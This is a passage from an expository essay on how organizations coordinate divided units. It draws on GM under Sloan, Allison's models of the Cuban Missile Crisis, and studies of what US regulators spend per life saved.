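Using normal costs was also meant to discourage price increases in a recession, when each car costs more to make because a factory spreads its fixed costs over fewer cars. Sloan argued that a company that raised its prices in response would sell even fewer.

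A target return can mislead a manager. Suppose a division earns $30 million on $100 million of capital and could invest another $50 million at 20 percent. If capital costs 10 percent, the investment would make the company $5 million a year better off. But it would lower the division's return from 30 percent to about 27, so a manager whose reputation depends on that return may turn it down. In a 1924 article quoted in The CFO's *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (1999), Brown wrote that management should not seek the highest possible rate of return, but should expand as long as each addition to volume earned at least the cost of the extra capital. GM's bonus plan, which Sloan described as putting corporate profit in the place of divisional profit, pushed managers the same way.

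Sloan's 1921 product policy gave each car division a price range so that the brands would compete less with one another. By 1925, GM's slogan was "a car for every purse and purpose". According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, a buyer might start with a Chevrolet and trade up over the years to an Oldsmobile, a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Buick brought out a cheaper model that earned $80 a car and sold 10,000 of them, 6,000 to people who would otherwise have bought an Oldsmobile that earned $150. The model would make sense for an independent Buick, which would gain $800,000, but it would leave GM $100,000 worse off because Oldsmobile would lose $900,000.

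Forecasts took longer to fix. Until 1924 no one at head office coordinated the divisions' sales plans, so several divisions could each expect to gain customers at the others' expense. That year some division managers were far too optimistic, and GM again built too many cars. Sloan then had dealers report their sales every ten days, as Quartz explains in its summary of his memoir. Each car division combined these reports into a monthly forecast, and the company ordered supplies no more than three months ahead, according to *Inventory Control*, an engineering paper from the early 1930s.

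Kashyap and Wilcox (1993), in *Production and Inventory Control at the General Motors Corporation*, examined monthly data on GM's production, sales and inventories from 1924 to 1940. The company seems to have aimed for a fixed level of inventory relative to expected sales and, less strongly, for steady production. So although GM had several car divisions, its output followed one fairly stable rule. The data can't show that this rule was the most profitable one.

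### Whose account this is

The best-known version of this history comes from Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962) and Sloan's memoir *My Years with General Motors* (1964). Chandler and Sloan both credit GM's rise past Ford to its organization. Ford had dominated the industry with one cheap car, the Model T. Chandler considered GM's design an invention. According to American Heritage, he thought no management expert would have recommended it in 1920, because no organization had ever tried it.

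The two accounts are not independent. Link found that Sloan hired Chandler in 1956 to search GM's archives, and that Chandler wrote two chapters of the first full draft of the memoir. In return for access, Chandler had to let Sloan and another GM executive review whatever he wrote about GM in his own book. In the 1957 interview with Chandler and the memoir's ghostwriter, Brown described Sloan's achievement as centralization. He thought Sloan got managers who had behaved like owners to accept that they served GM's shareholders.

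A simpler explanation for GM's success is that it learned to keep production in line with sales. *The Importance of Adjusting Production to Sales in the Early Automobile Industry* presents evidence that Ford was the first to develop methods for doing this, and that GM overtook Ford only after it began using similar methods in 1924. If this is right, GM's forecasts mattered more than its organizational structure, though its divisions might not have shared forecasts without a head office to insist on it.

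### Orders and shared premises

GM used several tools that economists and organization theorists have since studied separately. The simplest is authority. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because he is told to, not because the other department pays more. Giving orders saves the company from negotiating a price for every task. Herbert Simon argued in 1951 that an employee agrees in advance to follow orders, within limits, in exchange for a wage. This arrangement suits both sides when neither knows yet which tasks will need doing.

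Authority can hold a company to one person's goals. Henry Ford bought out every other shareholder in his company and, as Link describes, ran it for production rather than profit. For years the company funded a newspaper, known for its antisemitic campaign, that never made a profit. But Ford's colleagues brought all important questions to him, and he gave or withdrew his consent unpredictably, so having a single decision-maker did not make the company's decisions consistent.

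No manager can give an order for every decision. Simon argued more broadly that an organization guides its members by supplying the *premises* of their decisions, meaning the facts and aims they take as given. GM's managers still chose their own production schedules, but they started from the same dealer reports and standard volume. The limit on supply orders was a routine that managers could follow without asking head office, and it could prevent a repeat of 1920 even if they disagreed about the next year's sales.

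### What an engine should cost inside the company

A company can also let its divisions trade with each other at an internal price. Suppose an engine division makes Q engines a week, and one more engine would cost it Q dollars to make. That engine would be worth 100 − Q dollars to the car division.

If the price is $50, the engine division produces 50 units, because the next one would cost more than $50 to make. The car division buys 50, because the next one would be worth less than $50 to it. The first unit is worth almost $100 more than it costs and the last is worth nothing extra, so the gain averages $50 a unit, or $2,500 in all, which is the most the company can gain at any quantity. Neither division needs to know the other's costs, and nobody has to tell them how many units to trade.

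If the engine division can set the price to suit itself, it charges $66.67 and sells 33.3 units:

| | Price of $50 | Engine division sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Units traded | 50 | 33.3 |
| Engine division's profit | $1,250 | $1,667 |
| Car division's profit | $1,250 | $556 |
| Company's total gain | $2,500 | $2,222 |

The company loses $278 a week, about 11 percent, because it does not make units that would be worth more than they cost, including some that would cost $34 or $35 and be worth $65 or $66. If the car division sets the price instead, the company loses the same amount, but the price falls to $33.33 and the car division gets the larger share of the profit.

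Head office could set the price at $50, but it needs both divisions' figures to calculate that price. If the engine division claims that its next unit costs 2Q dollars instead of Q, head office will set 2Q equal to 100 − Q and arrive at 33.3 units and $66.67, the same quantity and price the engine division would have chosen itself. If there is an outside market for similar engines, head office could use the market price. Otherwise it can pay the engine division's manager a share of the whole company's profit, so that he has no reason to exaggerate his costs. But he then receives only a small part of any saving he makes in his own factory, which is the same problem Holmström's five consultants have.

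### When everyone wants the same thing

Even managers with identical goals have to decide who should know what. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem for teams, which they defined as groups whose members want the same outcome but have different information. They worked out how to find the best combination of reports and decision rules, given the cost of communication.

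Suppose next month's sales of a car will be either 10,000 or 6,000, with equal chances. Each car sold makes a $100 profit, and each unsold one loses $60. The sales office learns from dealers which it will be, but the factory doesn't. The factory's best choice is to build 10,000 cars, which earns $1 million in a good month and $360,000 in a bad one, or $680,000 on average. If it had the sales office's report, it would build the right number each time and earn $800,000 on average. The report is therefore worth $120,000 a month, and a united company would pay for it if it cost less than that.

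At the higher price, the factory will sometimes build cars that the sales office knew nobody would buy. The company is still following the best available plan, although an outsider could easily think its parts were working against each other. Divided information is therefore a failure only if the company would have gained more from sharing it than the sharing cost.

Team theory assumes honest reports, so it only partly covers GM's forecasting failure in 1924. Some managers were too optimistic about their own divisions, whether or not they meant to mislead anyone. The ten-day reports dealt with the problem in either case. They showed head office what dealers had actually sold, so it depended less on what division managers hoped to sell.

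### Division heads on the policy committees

In the usual description of the multidivisional firm, division heads run daily operations but stay out of decisions about strategy and capital. Economist Oliver Williamson developed the theory behind this rule and wanted to stop division heads from steering money toward their own units. Evidence on internal budgets gives some support for his concern.

For most of its successful years, GM broke the rule that planning should be separate from operations, according to Freeland's *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*. The book draws on executives' papers and on internal memos that the government's 1949 antitrust suit brought to light. Du Pont, which held about a quarter of GM's voting stock, kept pressing for strict separation, and Sloan kept resisting. In a 1945 letter he defended the committee that approved GM's policies, authorized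 its spending and reviewed the divisions' results. The heads of all five car divisions sat on it, and Sloan wrote that he could not imagine a more scientific way to apply the whole organization's ability to a problem. In his memoir he called such arrangements exceptions.

Freeland's explanation is that head office needs the consent of the people it directs. It can punish a division head for disobeying an order, but it rarely knows enough to tell whether he has carried out the order well. For example, it may not be able to tell that the engine division is overstating its costs. A division head who helped to make a policy is more likely to apply it in good faith and to volunteer what he knows. But gaining his consent this way may lead to a worse allocation of capital, since he also votes on his own budget.

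After Sloan and other executives gave up management but stayed on the board, they began to agree with the outside owners and even rejected views they had once defended. This suggests that much of the conflict came from people's roles in the company, so replacing the managers would not have ended it.

GM adopted the strict separation in 1958, and its long decline followed. Chevrolet's return on investment reportedly fell from 55.4 percent in 1964 to 10.3 percent in 1969. Freeland (2000), in *Consent Destroyed*, blames the new structure for destroying the divisions' consent, but other things changed too. GM had begun losing small-car buyers to Volkswagen and other foreign makers in the mid-1950s. Freeland also describes how Du Pont's representatives left the board in November 1959 because of the antitrust judgment. Managers then no longer had a dominant shareholder watching them. Powers and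 Steward (2010), in *Alfred P. Sloan's 1921 repositioning strategy*, attribute part of the decline to GM's later departures from Sloan's price ranges.

The timing also doesn't fully fit Freeland's theory. AcaWiki's *The myth of the M-Form?*, a summary of his 1996 article, dates the loss of consent to the period from 1946 to 1958, when GM's president began to treat the divisions' committee as a rubber stamp. Yet *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* describes those years as the most profitable in GM's history and as a time when the corporation was at war with itself. A company that in some years sold more than half the cars in North America could presumably withstand much internal conflict. Freeland makes a strong case that GM's success doesn't prove the merits of strict separation, since GM mostly did without it. The evidence that consent caused the success is weaker, because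 it comes mainly from one company.

### Whether other firms gained by copying the design

Williamson predicted that large firms with the multidivisional form would come closer to maximizing profit than those organized by function. Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, tested this on oil companies from 1955 to 1973. Companies with the new form were more profitable while it was still spreading through the industry, but Armour and Teece found no difference after that. Teece (1980), in *Internal Organization and Economic Performance*, asked the same question about the leading firms of other industries, and researchers usually cite it in favor of the form.

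The selection argument predicts that this advantage will disappear, since the gain from a better method shrinks as rivals copy it. Winter's conditions were easier to meet here than in weaving or football, because some firms had already adopted the form and others could copy it from an organization chart. But the early adopters may have had better managers, whose firms would have earned more under any structure, and the later companies may have had the least to gain from changing. Both possibilities are hard to exclude because no one assigned the structure at random, as Bloom and colleagues did with management advice in India.

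A later paper, *Cooperative Versus Competitive Structures in Related and Unrelated Diversified Firms*, argues that the best structure for a multidivisional firm depends on whether its businesses are related. Divisions that share technology or customers, as GM's did, need arrangements that encourage cooperation, while a company that owns unrelated businesses gains more by making them compete for capital. Pay based on each division's own profit would suit a company with unrelated businesses, but it could do harm in a company with related ones by encouraging an engine division to overcharge the other divisions.

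### What unity cost

Headquarters needed staff to audit the divisions, compare forecasts and check prices. GM had each division's controller, who was in charge of its accounts, report to both the division's manager and the controller at headquarters. This made it harder for a manager to hide bad results, but the manager also had to work every day beside someone who reported on him.

Bargaining took time as well. Owners and executives argued for decades about who should sit on which committee, and both sides had plausible reasons. In the engine example, an afternoon of haggling over a price that might change next month could easily cost as much as the $278 at stake.

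The price ranges reduced local initiative at GM. A division head who saw an opening in another brand's range was supposed to leave it alone, even if the other brand did nothing about it. Head office could also overlook markets that looked small to it. GM reacted slowly to the demand for economy cars in the 1950s because they brought in only a tiny part of its profits, though the same market might have been an independent company's whole business.

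Williamson asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more, if head office leaves the divisions alone and steps in only when that would help. A division head has less reason to earn profits if he expects head office to give them to weaker divisions. Information also deteriorates on its way up. If a report passes through five layers of management and each loses or distorts a tenth of it, only 59 percent arrives intact. Canbäck (2002) lists such distortion among four disadvantages of size that Williamson identified, together with weaker incentives, insulated bureaucracies and the effects of narrow specialization on morale. The multidivisional form can reduce these disadvantages, but Canbäck's review found that they tend to cancel out the advantages of size, so a company's size is not strongly related to its performance.

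## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the idea of the state as a single actor

A government has much the same problem as GM's head office. Its departments have their own budgets, chiefs and information, and it can't judge them by yearly profit. Yet writers on foreign policy say that "Moscow" wanted something or that "Washington" refused it. The best-known test of treating a state as a single actor is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Historians can now compare what each government did with what the people inside it knew and wanted, because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings and historians gained partial access to Soviet records in the 1990s.

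### Why theorists treat states as single actors

Governments usually deliberate in secret, but an analyst who treats a state as one decision-maker can still predict its behavior from facts outsiders can see, such as its location and weapons.

Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence around 1960 shows how much treating a state as a single actor can explain. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, and either could destroy nearly all of the other's by firing first. Each has a reason to attack, if only because it fears that the other will. Now suppose one country has 100 missiles and the other has 50, and both keep them on submarines that nobody can find. Neither can prevent retaliation, so a rational government would not attack. Schelling concluded that peace depends more on each side's ability to strike back than on equal numbers. His argument works without any details about ministries,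 but it assumes that each government controls its own missiles.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz added an argument based on competition. No world government protects states, so each has to protect itself. Those that do this badly lose wars and influence, and other states copy the successful ones, as several armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. By this argument, a state whose army and foreign ministry worked against each other should fall behind one whose policies fitted together. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from the economics of markets and, like Alchian, thought competition could have this effect even if some winners were merely lucky.

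The evidence on firms gives reason to doubt that competition quickly eliminates poorly coordinated states. States rarely cease to exist, and hardly any have disappeared through conquest since 1945. A country that loses a war usually keeps most of its territory and its ministries, and the outcome depends on its size and wealth as well as its coordination. A better defense of the unitary actor assumption is that extreme danger makes officials put their quarrels aside. If so, a nuclear crisis should bring a state as close as it ever gets to acting as one person.

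### Three explanations of one crisis

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites that Soviet crews were building in western Cuba for nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. President Kennedy learned of them two days later and called together a group of advisers, the Executive Committee (ExCom). On October 22 he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

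Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained the Cuban Missile Crisis in three ways in a 1969 article and in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). His *rational actor* model treats a government as one person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option would lead. To explain an action, an analyst looks for the goal that the action would best serve.

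The *organizational process* model treats the same action as the output of large organizations following established routines, much as the department store's buyer followed his markup rules. Leaders can choose among existing routines but can seldom create new ones quickly. Allison gives the example of Tsar Nicholas of Russia, who in 1914 could mobilize all of his army or none of it, because the army had no workable plan for partial mobilization.

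In the *governmental politics* model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the result may be something that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game shown on a screen, where viewers can see the moves but not who makes them. Viewers assume that one player is moving the pieces. After several games, they might suspect that one group moves the rooks by a fixed routine while another moves the bishops, or that several players bargain over each move.

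### Why the Soviet Union sent the missiles

In the 1960s, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush gave the standard rational-actor explanation for the Soviet deployment. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and putting missiles in Cuba was a cheap way to narrow the gap. If Khrushchev had only wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba, a small number of medium-range missiles would have been enough. But he also sent equipment for intermediate-range missiles, which were larger, more expensive and easier to spot.

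Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out a flaw in this kind of reasoning. A rational actor can have several goals, and the action that best serves them together need not be the best for each one. Suppose Khrushchev rated sending ordinary troops at 10 for defending Cuba and 0 for the nuclear balance, and sending missiles at 8 and 7. He would choose missiles, with a total of 15 against 10 for troops. An analyst who noticed that troops would have protected Cuba better might wrongly conclude that Khrushchev didn't care about protecting it.

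Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev cared about defending Cuba. He proposed the missile plan in the spring of 1962, a year after American-backed Cuban exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs, and he spoke to colleagues about both Cuba's defense and the nuclear balance. The second edition of Allison and Zelikow's *Essence of Decision* (1999), which draws on the White House tapes and Soviet sources, gives more weight to a third goal, forcing the Western powers out of Berlin. The bargaining model adds less here, because Khrushchev seems to have pushed the plan through with few objections, although Allison had suggested that Soviet leaders might have backed it for different reasons.

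### Why nobody hid them

Soviet ships carried the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, with soldiers crowded below deck. Construction crews then built the launch sites in plain view from the air, in a pattern that American analysts already knew from photographs of the Soviet Union. A single actor who wanted to keep the missiles secret would hardly have left the sites exposed.

Allison's explanation is that different organizations ran the two stages. Specialists in secrecy planned the shipping, but the construction crews had built missile sites only in the Soviet Union, where they did not usually camouflage them. The crews followed their standard instructions and began to cover the sites only after Kennedy announced the discovery. Bendor and Hammond allow that the layout may have had sound engineering reasons, but those reasons don't explain the missing camouflage.

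According to later accounts by Soviet officers, Khrushchev also received bad information. A delegation that visited Cuba before the deployment told him that palm trees would hide the missiles, but officers who saw the terrain thought this was absurd. Khrushchev may therefore have made a reasonable choice given what he was told.

### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, a diplomatic approach, a secret offer to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade is easy to defend as a rational choice. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, so doing nothing would have made his other promises less credible. An invasion would have set American soldiers against thousands of Soviet ones. A blockade was firm, but it left Khrushchev to decide the next step, and any clash would take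 place in the Caribbean, where the American navy was much stronger. However, the blockade did nothing about the missiles already on the island.

The tapes confirm that on the first day Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned toward a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, which included airfields and storage depots, and arrived at a strike of at least 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft). Their manuals classified the missiles as mobile, so they assumed that the crews might move them before the bombs fell. In the second week, after the blockade was in place, a closer examination showed that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. In Allison's account, the manuals' classification had helped to remove the surgical strike from the president's options.

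General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, told Kennedy that he could promise to destroy no more than 90 percent of the missiles. If each of 24 launchers had a 90 percent chance of destruction, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8 percent.

Allison considered Sweeney's figure too pessimistic. But evidence from the Soviet side suggests that Kennedy had more reason for caution than he knew. There were about 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate at the time, and they had nuclear warheads for battlefield weapons that American planners did not know were there.

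Bargaining also influenced the choice. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, argued that a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Advisers who wanted a strike could accept a blockade as a first step toward one, and those who feared war could hope that the blockade would be enough. E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* notes that the officials in Allison's account behave much as states do in Waltz's theory, because each looks after its own interests.

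Allison expected an official's views to follow largely from his post. The heads of the armed services all favored an attack, which fits this expectation. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was an early supporter of the blockade. Douglas Dillon, the secretary of the treasury, wanted a strike, and so did Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had no department to represent.

### How much the president controlled

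In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that Allison had underrated the president's influence. Presidents appoint the heads of most agencies and decide whose advice they hear, and Kennedy chose who sat in the ExCom. Krasner also objected that if policy is nobody's choice, voters can't hold anyone responsible for it.

The tapes support Krasner on how the crisis ended. On October 27 Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his missiles if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of the ExCom opposed the trade, but Kennedy thought most people would consider it fair. That evening his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave within months. Only a few advisers knew, so most senior officials were defending a policy the president had already given up.

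Historians have also dropped one of the standard examples of bureaucratic disobedience. Allison wrote that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters removed before the crisis and that officials had failed to do it. Later research found that in August 1962 Kennedy had only asked what could be done to get them out.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both had weaker control over units far from their capitals. Also on October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. An American U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Neither leader had chosen either event, but members of the ExCom treated their opponent as a single actor and mistook the shooting for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. Kennedy nevertheless put off the retaliation that they had agreed on in advance for such a case.

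### A divided government and an uninformed one

Bendor and Hammond classify models of government by how many decision-makers there are, whether they share goals, whether they are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. They argue that Allison's two alternatives to the rational actor model are hard to tell apart, since both seem to involve people with conflicting goals and limited reasoning. Officials can fail to coordinate even when they all want the same thing, as in Marschak and Radner's theory of teams.

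The American discovery of the missiles involved both problems. On September 19 the heads of the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Their organizations already had some evidence that it would. Shipping experts had noticed that two Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. A CIA agent had seen the rear of a long-range missile on September 12, but such reports took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington, because sending them faster would have put agents at greater risk. Refugees had reported countless missiles, but most were imaginary. Allison judged the September estimate reasonable on the evidence available. The delay in agents' reports would have occurred even if everyone involved had wanted the same thing.

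On October 4 officials agreed that a U-2 should fly over western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later. The Air Force and the CIA spent part of that time disputing whose pilots should fly, although both wanted the photographs. According to later accounts, cloud caused several days of the delay, and the earlier lack of flights was partly due to senior officials' fear of the diplomatic damage from losing a plane. Disunity therefore probably delayed the photographs by a few days, but Kennedy thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if they had come a week later.

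A surprise can also occur between two perfectly united states. Bendor and Hammond describe a game in which the United States watches Cuba either intensively or casually, while the Soviet Union either sends missiles or doesn't. They give the United States these payoffs:

| | Missiles in Cuba | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive watch | 1 | −1 |
| Casual watch | −1 | 2 |

If the Americans always watched closely, the Soviet Union would not send missiles. The Americans would then relax, and it would pay to send them after all. Neither side can afford to be predictable, so in equilibrium each one leaves its choice partly to chance. The Americans do equally well with either kind of watch when the probability of missiles, p, satisfies

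p − (1 − p) = −p + 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. At that point a united and rational American government would sometimes watch casually, and would sometimes miss the missiles. Bendor and Hammond conclude that Allison's version of the rational actor was too simple to be a fair test. It has no place for uncertainty or for the other side's reply.

David Welch compared the other two models with the historical record and also found them weaker than their reputation. Hoyt (2000) lists his 1992 article among the most prominent critiques. The 1999 edition renamed the second model *organizational behavior* and rewrote much of the history. Bernstein contends in the review *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still doesn't explain the crisis or resolve some of the first edition's conceptual problems. The models remain useful as a checklist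 for investigators, but the crisis can't prove that any one of them is right, because Allison used the same event to develop them.

### Whether states are rational in another sense

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most states act rationally most of the time. Roberts (2023), a sympathetic reviewer, expects historians to accept this view readily. Mearsheimer and Rosato call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and leaders adopt it after real deliberation, regardless of the result. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, they therefore consider Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They count Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis as rational, but not his decision to go ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion 18 months earlier.

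Mearsheimer and Rosato deliberately make this standard much weaker than maximizing expected utility because they believe leaders almost never have the data to put meaningful probabilities on outcomes. The missile crisis supports this view. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at about one in a hundred. No single set of probabilities fits both men's estimates. Under Mearsheimer and Rosato's definition, a government with such disagreements can still be rational if it argues them out before the leader decides.

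*How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that the book misrepresents its opponents, because psychologists who revise one assumption about how leaders reason are not claiming that leaders are irrational. The article also finds conceptual problems with the idea of a credible theory. Almost any war had some respectable theory behind it, so a loose enough standard of credibility would make nearly every decision count as rational.

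### Whether groups correct their members' mistakes

Deliberation should help if people make different mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers is wrong 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 16 percent of the time. If a shared bias leads them all to the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 30 percent of the time.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested this with three large group experiments. They chose three biases that can make people hawkish, meaning readier to confront an opponent. People tend to take risks to avoid a loss, as in the paired gambles in the section on investment. They tend to assume an opponent did harm on purpose. They also think less of a proposal if it comes from an opponent, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In some groups one member had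 the final say, and in others everyone had an equal voice.

Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as uniform ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push policy in a hawkish direction.

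These experiments can't reproduce the stakes or the staff work of a real crisis. Still, two of the biases fit October 27 closely. The ExCom assumed that Moscow had meant to shoot down the U-2, and most of its members disliked a trade of missiles that Kennedy had been considering before Khrushchev proposed it. The experiments also weaken the common argument that psychology shouldn't be applied to states because individual quirks cancel out in a group. If its members share a bias, a group can be united and still make dominated choices.

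### Advisers and the leader who listens to them

If a state were a single actor with stable goals, its policy would not depend on who held office. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 foreign policy decision-makers were during the Cold War. More hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and leaders became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate. This held even after accounting for the leader's own disposition.

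A careful leader would allow for his advisers' leanings. Suppose a hawk recommends force in 80 percent of the crises that call for it and 60 percent of those that don't, and a dove recommends it in 30 percent and 5 percent. If a president initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a crisis calls for force, one hawk's recommendation of force should raise his estimate to 57 percent, and one dove's should raise it to 86 percent. About six hawks, each judging independently, would have to recommend force to raise his estimate as much as one dove would. The link between hawks and conflict suggests that real leaders allow for these leanings less than this, but the data don't show whether they do, because a president who already expects a confrontation may invite more hawks to the meeting.

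An adviser's post also affects how sure he sounds. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that analysts can often observe the size and position of an opponent's forces but find its domestic politics much harder to assess. Officials who deal with military questions therefore tend to express less uncertainty. In 1962 the CIA could count launchers in photographs, but the photographs did not show Khrushchev's intentions. A leader may give too much weight to the questions on which his advisers sound confident, even if they are all honest and agree on the goal.

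How well a government combines such reports depends partly on its institutions. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, distinguishes three types of system. In an *integrated* system, the diplomatic, military and intelligence agencies all report to the leader and can challenge one another's claims. In a *siloed* system, they report separately and share little, so nobody catches a mistake like the one about the palm trees. In a *fragmented* system, the agencies have little regular access to the leader. Jost finds miscalculation less likely in integrated systems, because the leader gets more information and competition between the agencies improves its quality.

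Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, tests the theory with a new data set covering many countries and with detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. He argues that so many leaders do without better institutions because the ones that inform a leader best also give the bureaucracy the power to punish him. Generals and diplomats who meet regularly and know what he knows can expose his failures or organize against him, so a leader who fears this may prefer to be less well informed.

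If such a government starts a war and loses, Jost argues that its leader was badly informed because he and the officials who could have warned him did not trust one another. An observer might miss this distrust and see a single actor that was united but badly informed, since one man decided and nobody argued.

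## What American regulators pay to save a life

A government has to decide within days and in secret during a foreign crisis, but it can take years to decide how far to reduce everyday risks, such as car crashes or chemicals at work. It often publishes estimates of what each safety measure will cost and how many deaths it will prevent. Economists have used these estimates to apply the test of equal trade-offs, which the first section illustrated with a hospital's budget.

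Suppose one agency's rule saves a life for every $1 million that companies spend on it, and another agency's rule costs $50 million per life. Moving $50 million from the second rule to the first costs one life and saves fifty. In general, moving D dollars from a rule that costs c₂ per life to one that costs c₁ saves

D / c₁ − D / c₂

lives. This is zero only when the two costs are equal. The costs that matter are those of the next dollar. If the first rule requires seat belts and every car already has them, another $50 million will buy nothing, however cheap the earlier lives were.

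### The cost of a year of life

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published analyses of 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on asbestos. They divided each measure's net cost, whoever paid it, by the years of life it saved. Preventing the death of a 45-year-old who then lives to 80 saves 35 years, before any adjustment for how far in the future those years are. Where they could, they revised the published figures to use the same definitions.

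The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost billions of dollars per year of life. The medians for different groups were far apart:

| Group of measures | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |
| Regulations considered by the highway safety agency | $78,000 |
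| Regulations considered by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | $88,000 |
| Regulations considered by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7,600,000 |

These gaps would do no harm if the government adopted the cheap measures and refused the expensive ones. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham tested whether it did, using the 185 measures for which they had national figures. They asked experts how widely each measure was used and found no relationship between its use and its cost per year of life saved. Tengs summarizes the result in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank.

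By their estimate, the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money first on the measures that cost least per year of life saved would have saved 1,230,000 years, a gain of about 60,000 lives annually. That plan adopts every measure that costs less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and no others.

In one of Tengs's examples, $45,000 a year moves from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, which costs $5.4 million per year of life saved, to screening newborns for sickle cell anemia, which costs $236 per year of life saved. The plants' workers and neighbors would lose about three days of life in total, and the children would gain 192 years. But every black newborn would then be screened, so the next $45,000 would have to go to something more expensive.

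### Rules that never took effect

Graham called the 60,000 lost lives "statistical murder" and cited the figure to Congress as evidence that the regulatory system needed reform. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) checked the 185 measures behind the figure and found that EPA had put into force only 11 of the 90 environmental ones. Tengs had testified that the study assumed no use for only 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 of the environmental measures as partly in use although no agency required them. If companies weren't spending money on those measures, that money couldn't be redirected to measures that would save more lives.

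Tengs said the experts she and Graham interviewed had told them that some companies adopted such controls without a rule. Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks it unlikely that a company would voluntarily adopt a control that costs millions of dollars per year of life saved and mostly benefits other people. Tengs defended the studies point by point in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), but according to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002), she still did not reveal which measures the study had counted as in use, or how widely. Without that list, nobody can tell how much of the money the study reallocated was actually being spent.

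The list also contains some measures more than once. One analyst estimated that controlling arsenic at glass plants would cost $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another estimated $51 million. Since estimates for one rule can differ by a factor of 22, a tenfold gap between two agencies' rules may reflect only differences between analysts.

More than half of the potential gain had little to do with regulators, because it would have come from medicine, for example from doctors advising patients to stop smoking. Many separate hospitals, insurers and practices provide American medical care, and few people would expect them to act as one agent. Less than 2 percent of the gain, or at most about 1,200 lives a year, would have come from the EPA rearranging its own rules. Tengs and Graham's separate calculation for 139 government regulations is closer to a test of whether the government acts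 as one agent. In that calculation, the same $4.11 billion could have saved 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. But the 139 presumably include most of the EPA measures that never took effect, so this doubling isn't reliable either.

### Lives saved in forty years

An older table, from 1986, had similar problems. John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, listed 44 federal regulations with costs ranging from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Scholars and politicians cited the table for years. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), Heinzerling found that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect, often because the agencies had judged them too costly. She argued that critics of regulation should count those decisions as successes.

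Morrall had also reduced the agencies' estimates of lives saved. He sometimes replaced their estimates of risk with lower ones, and he discounted future lives by 10 percent a year. A life saved t years from now then counts as

1 / (1 + r)ᵗ

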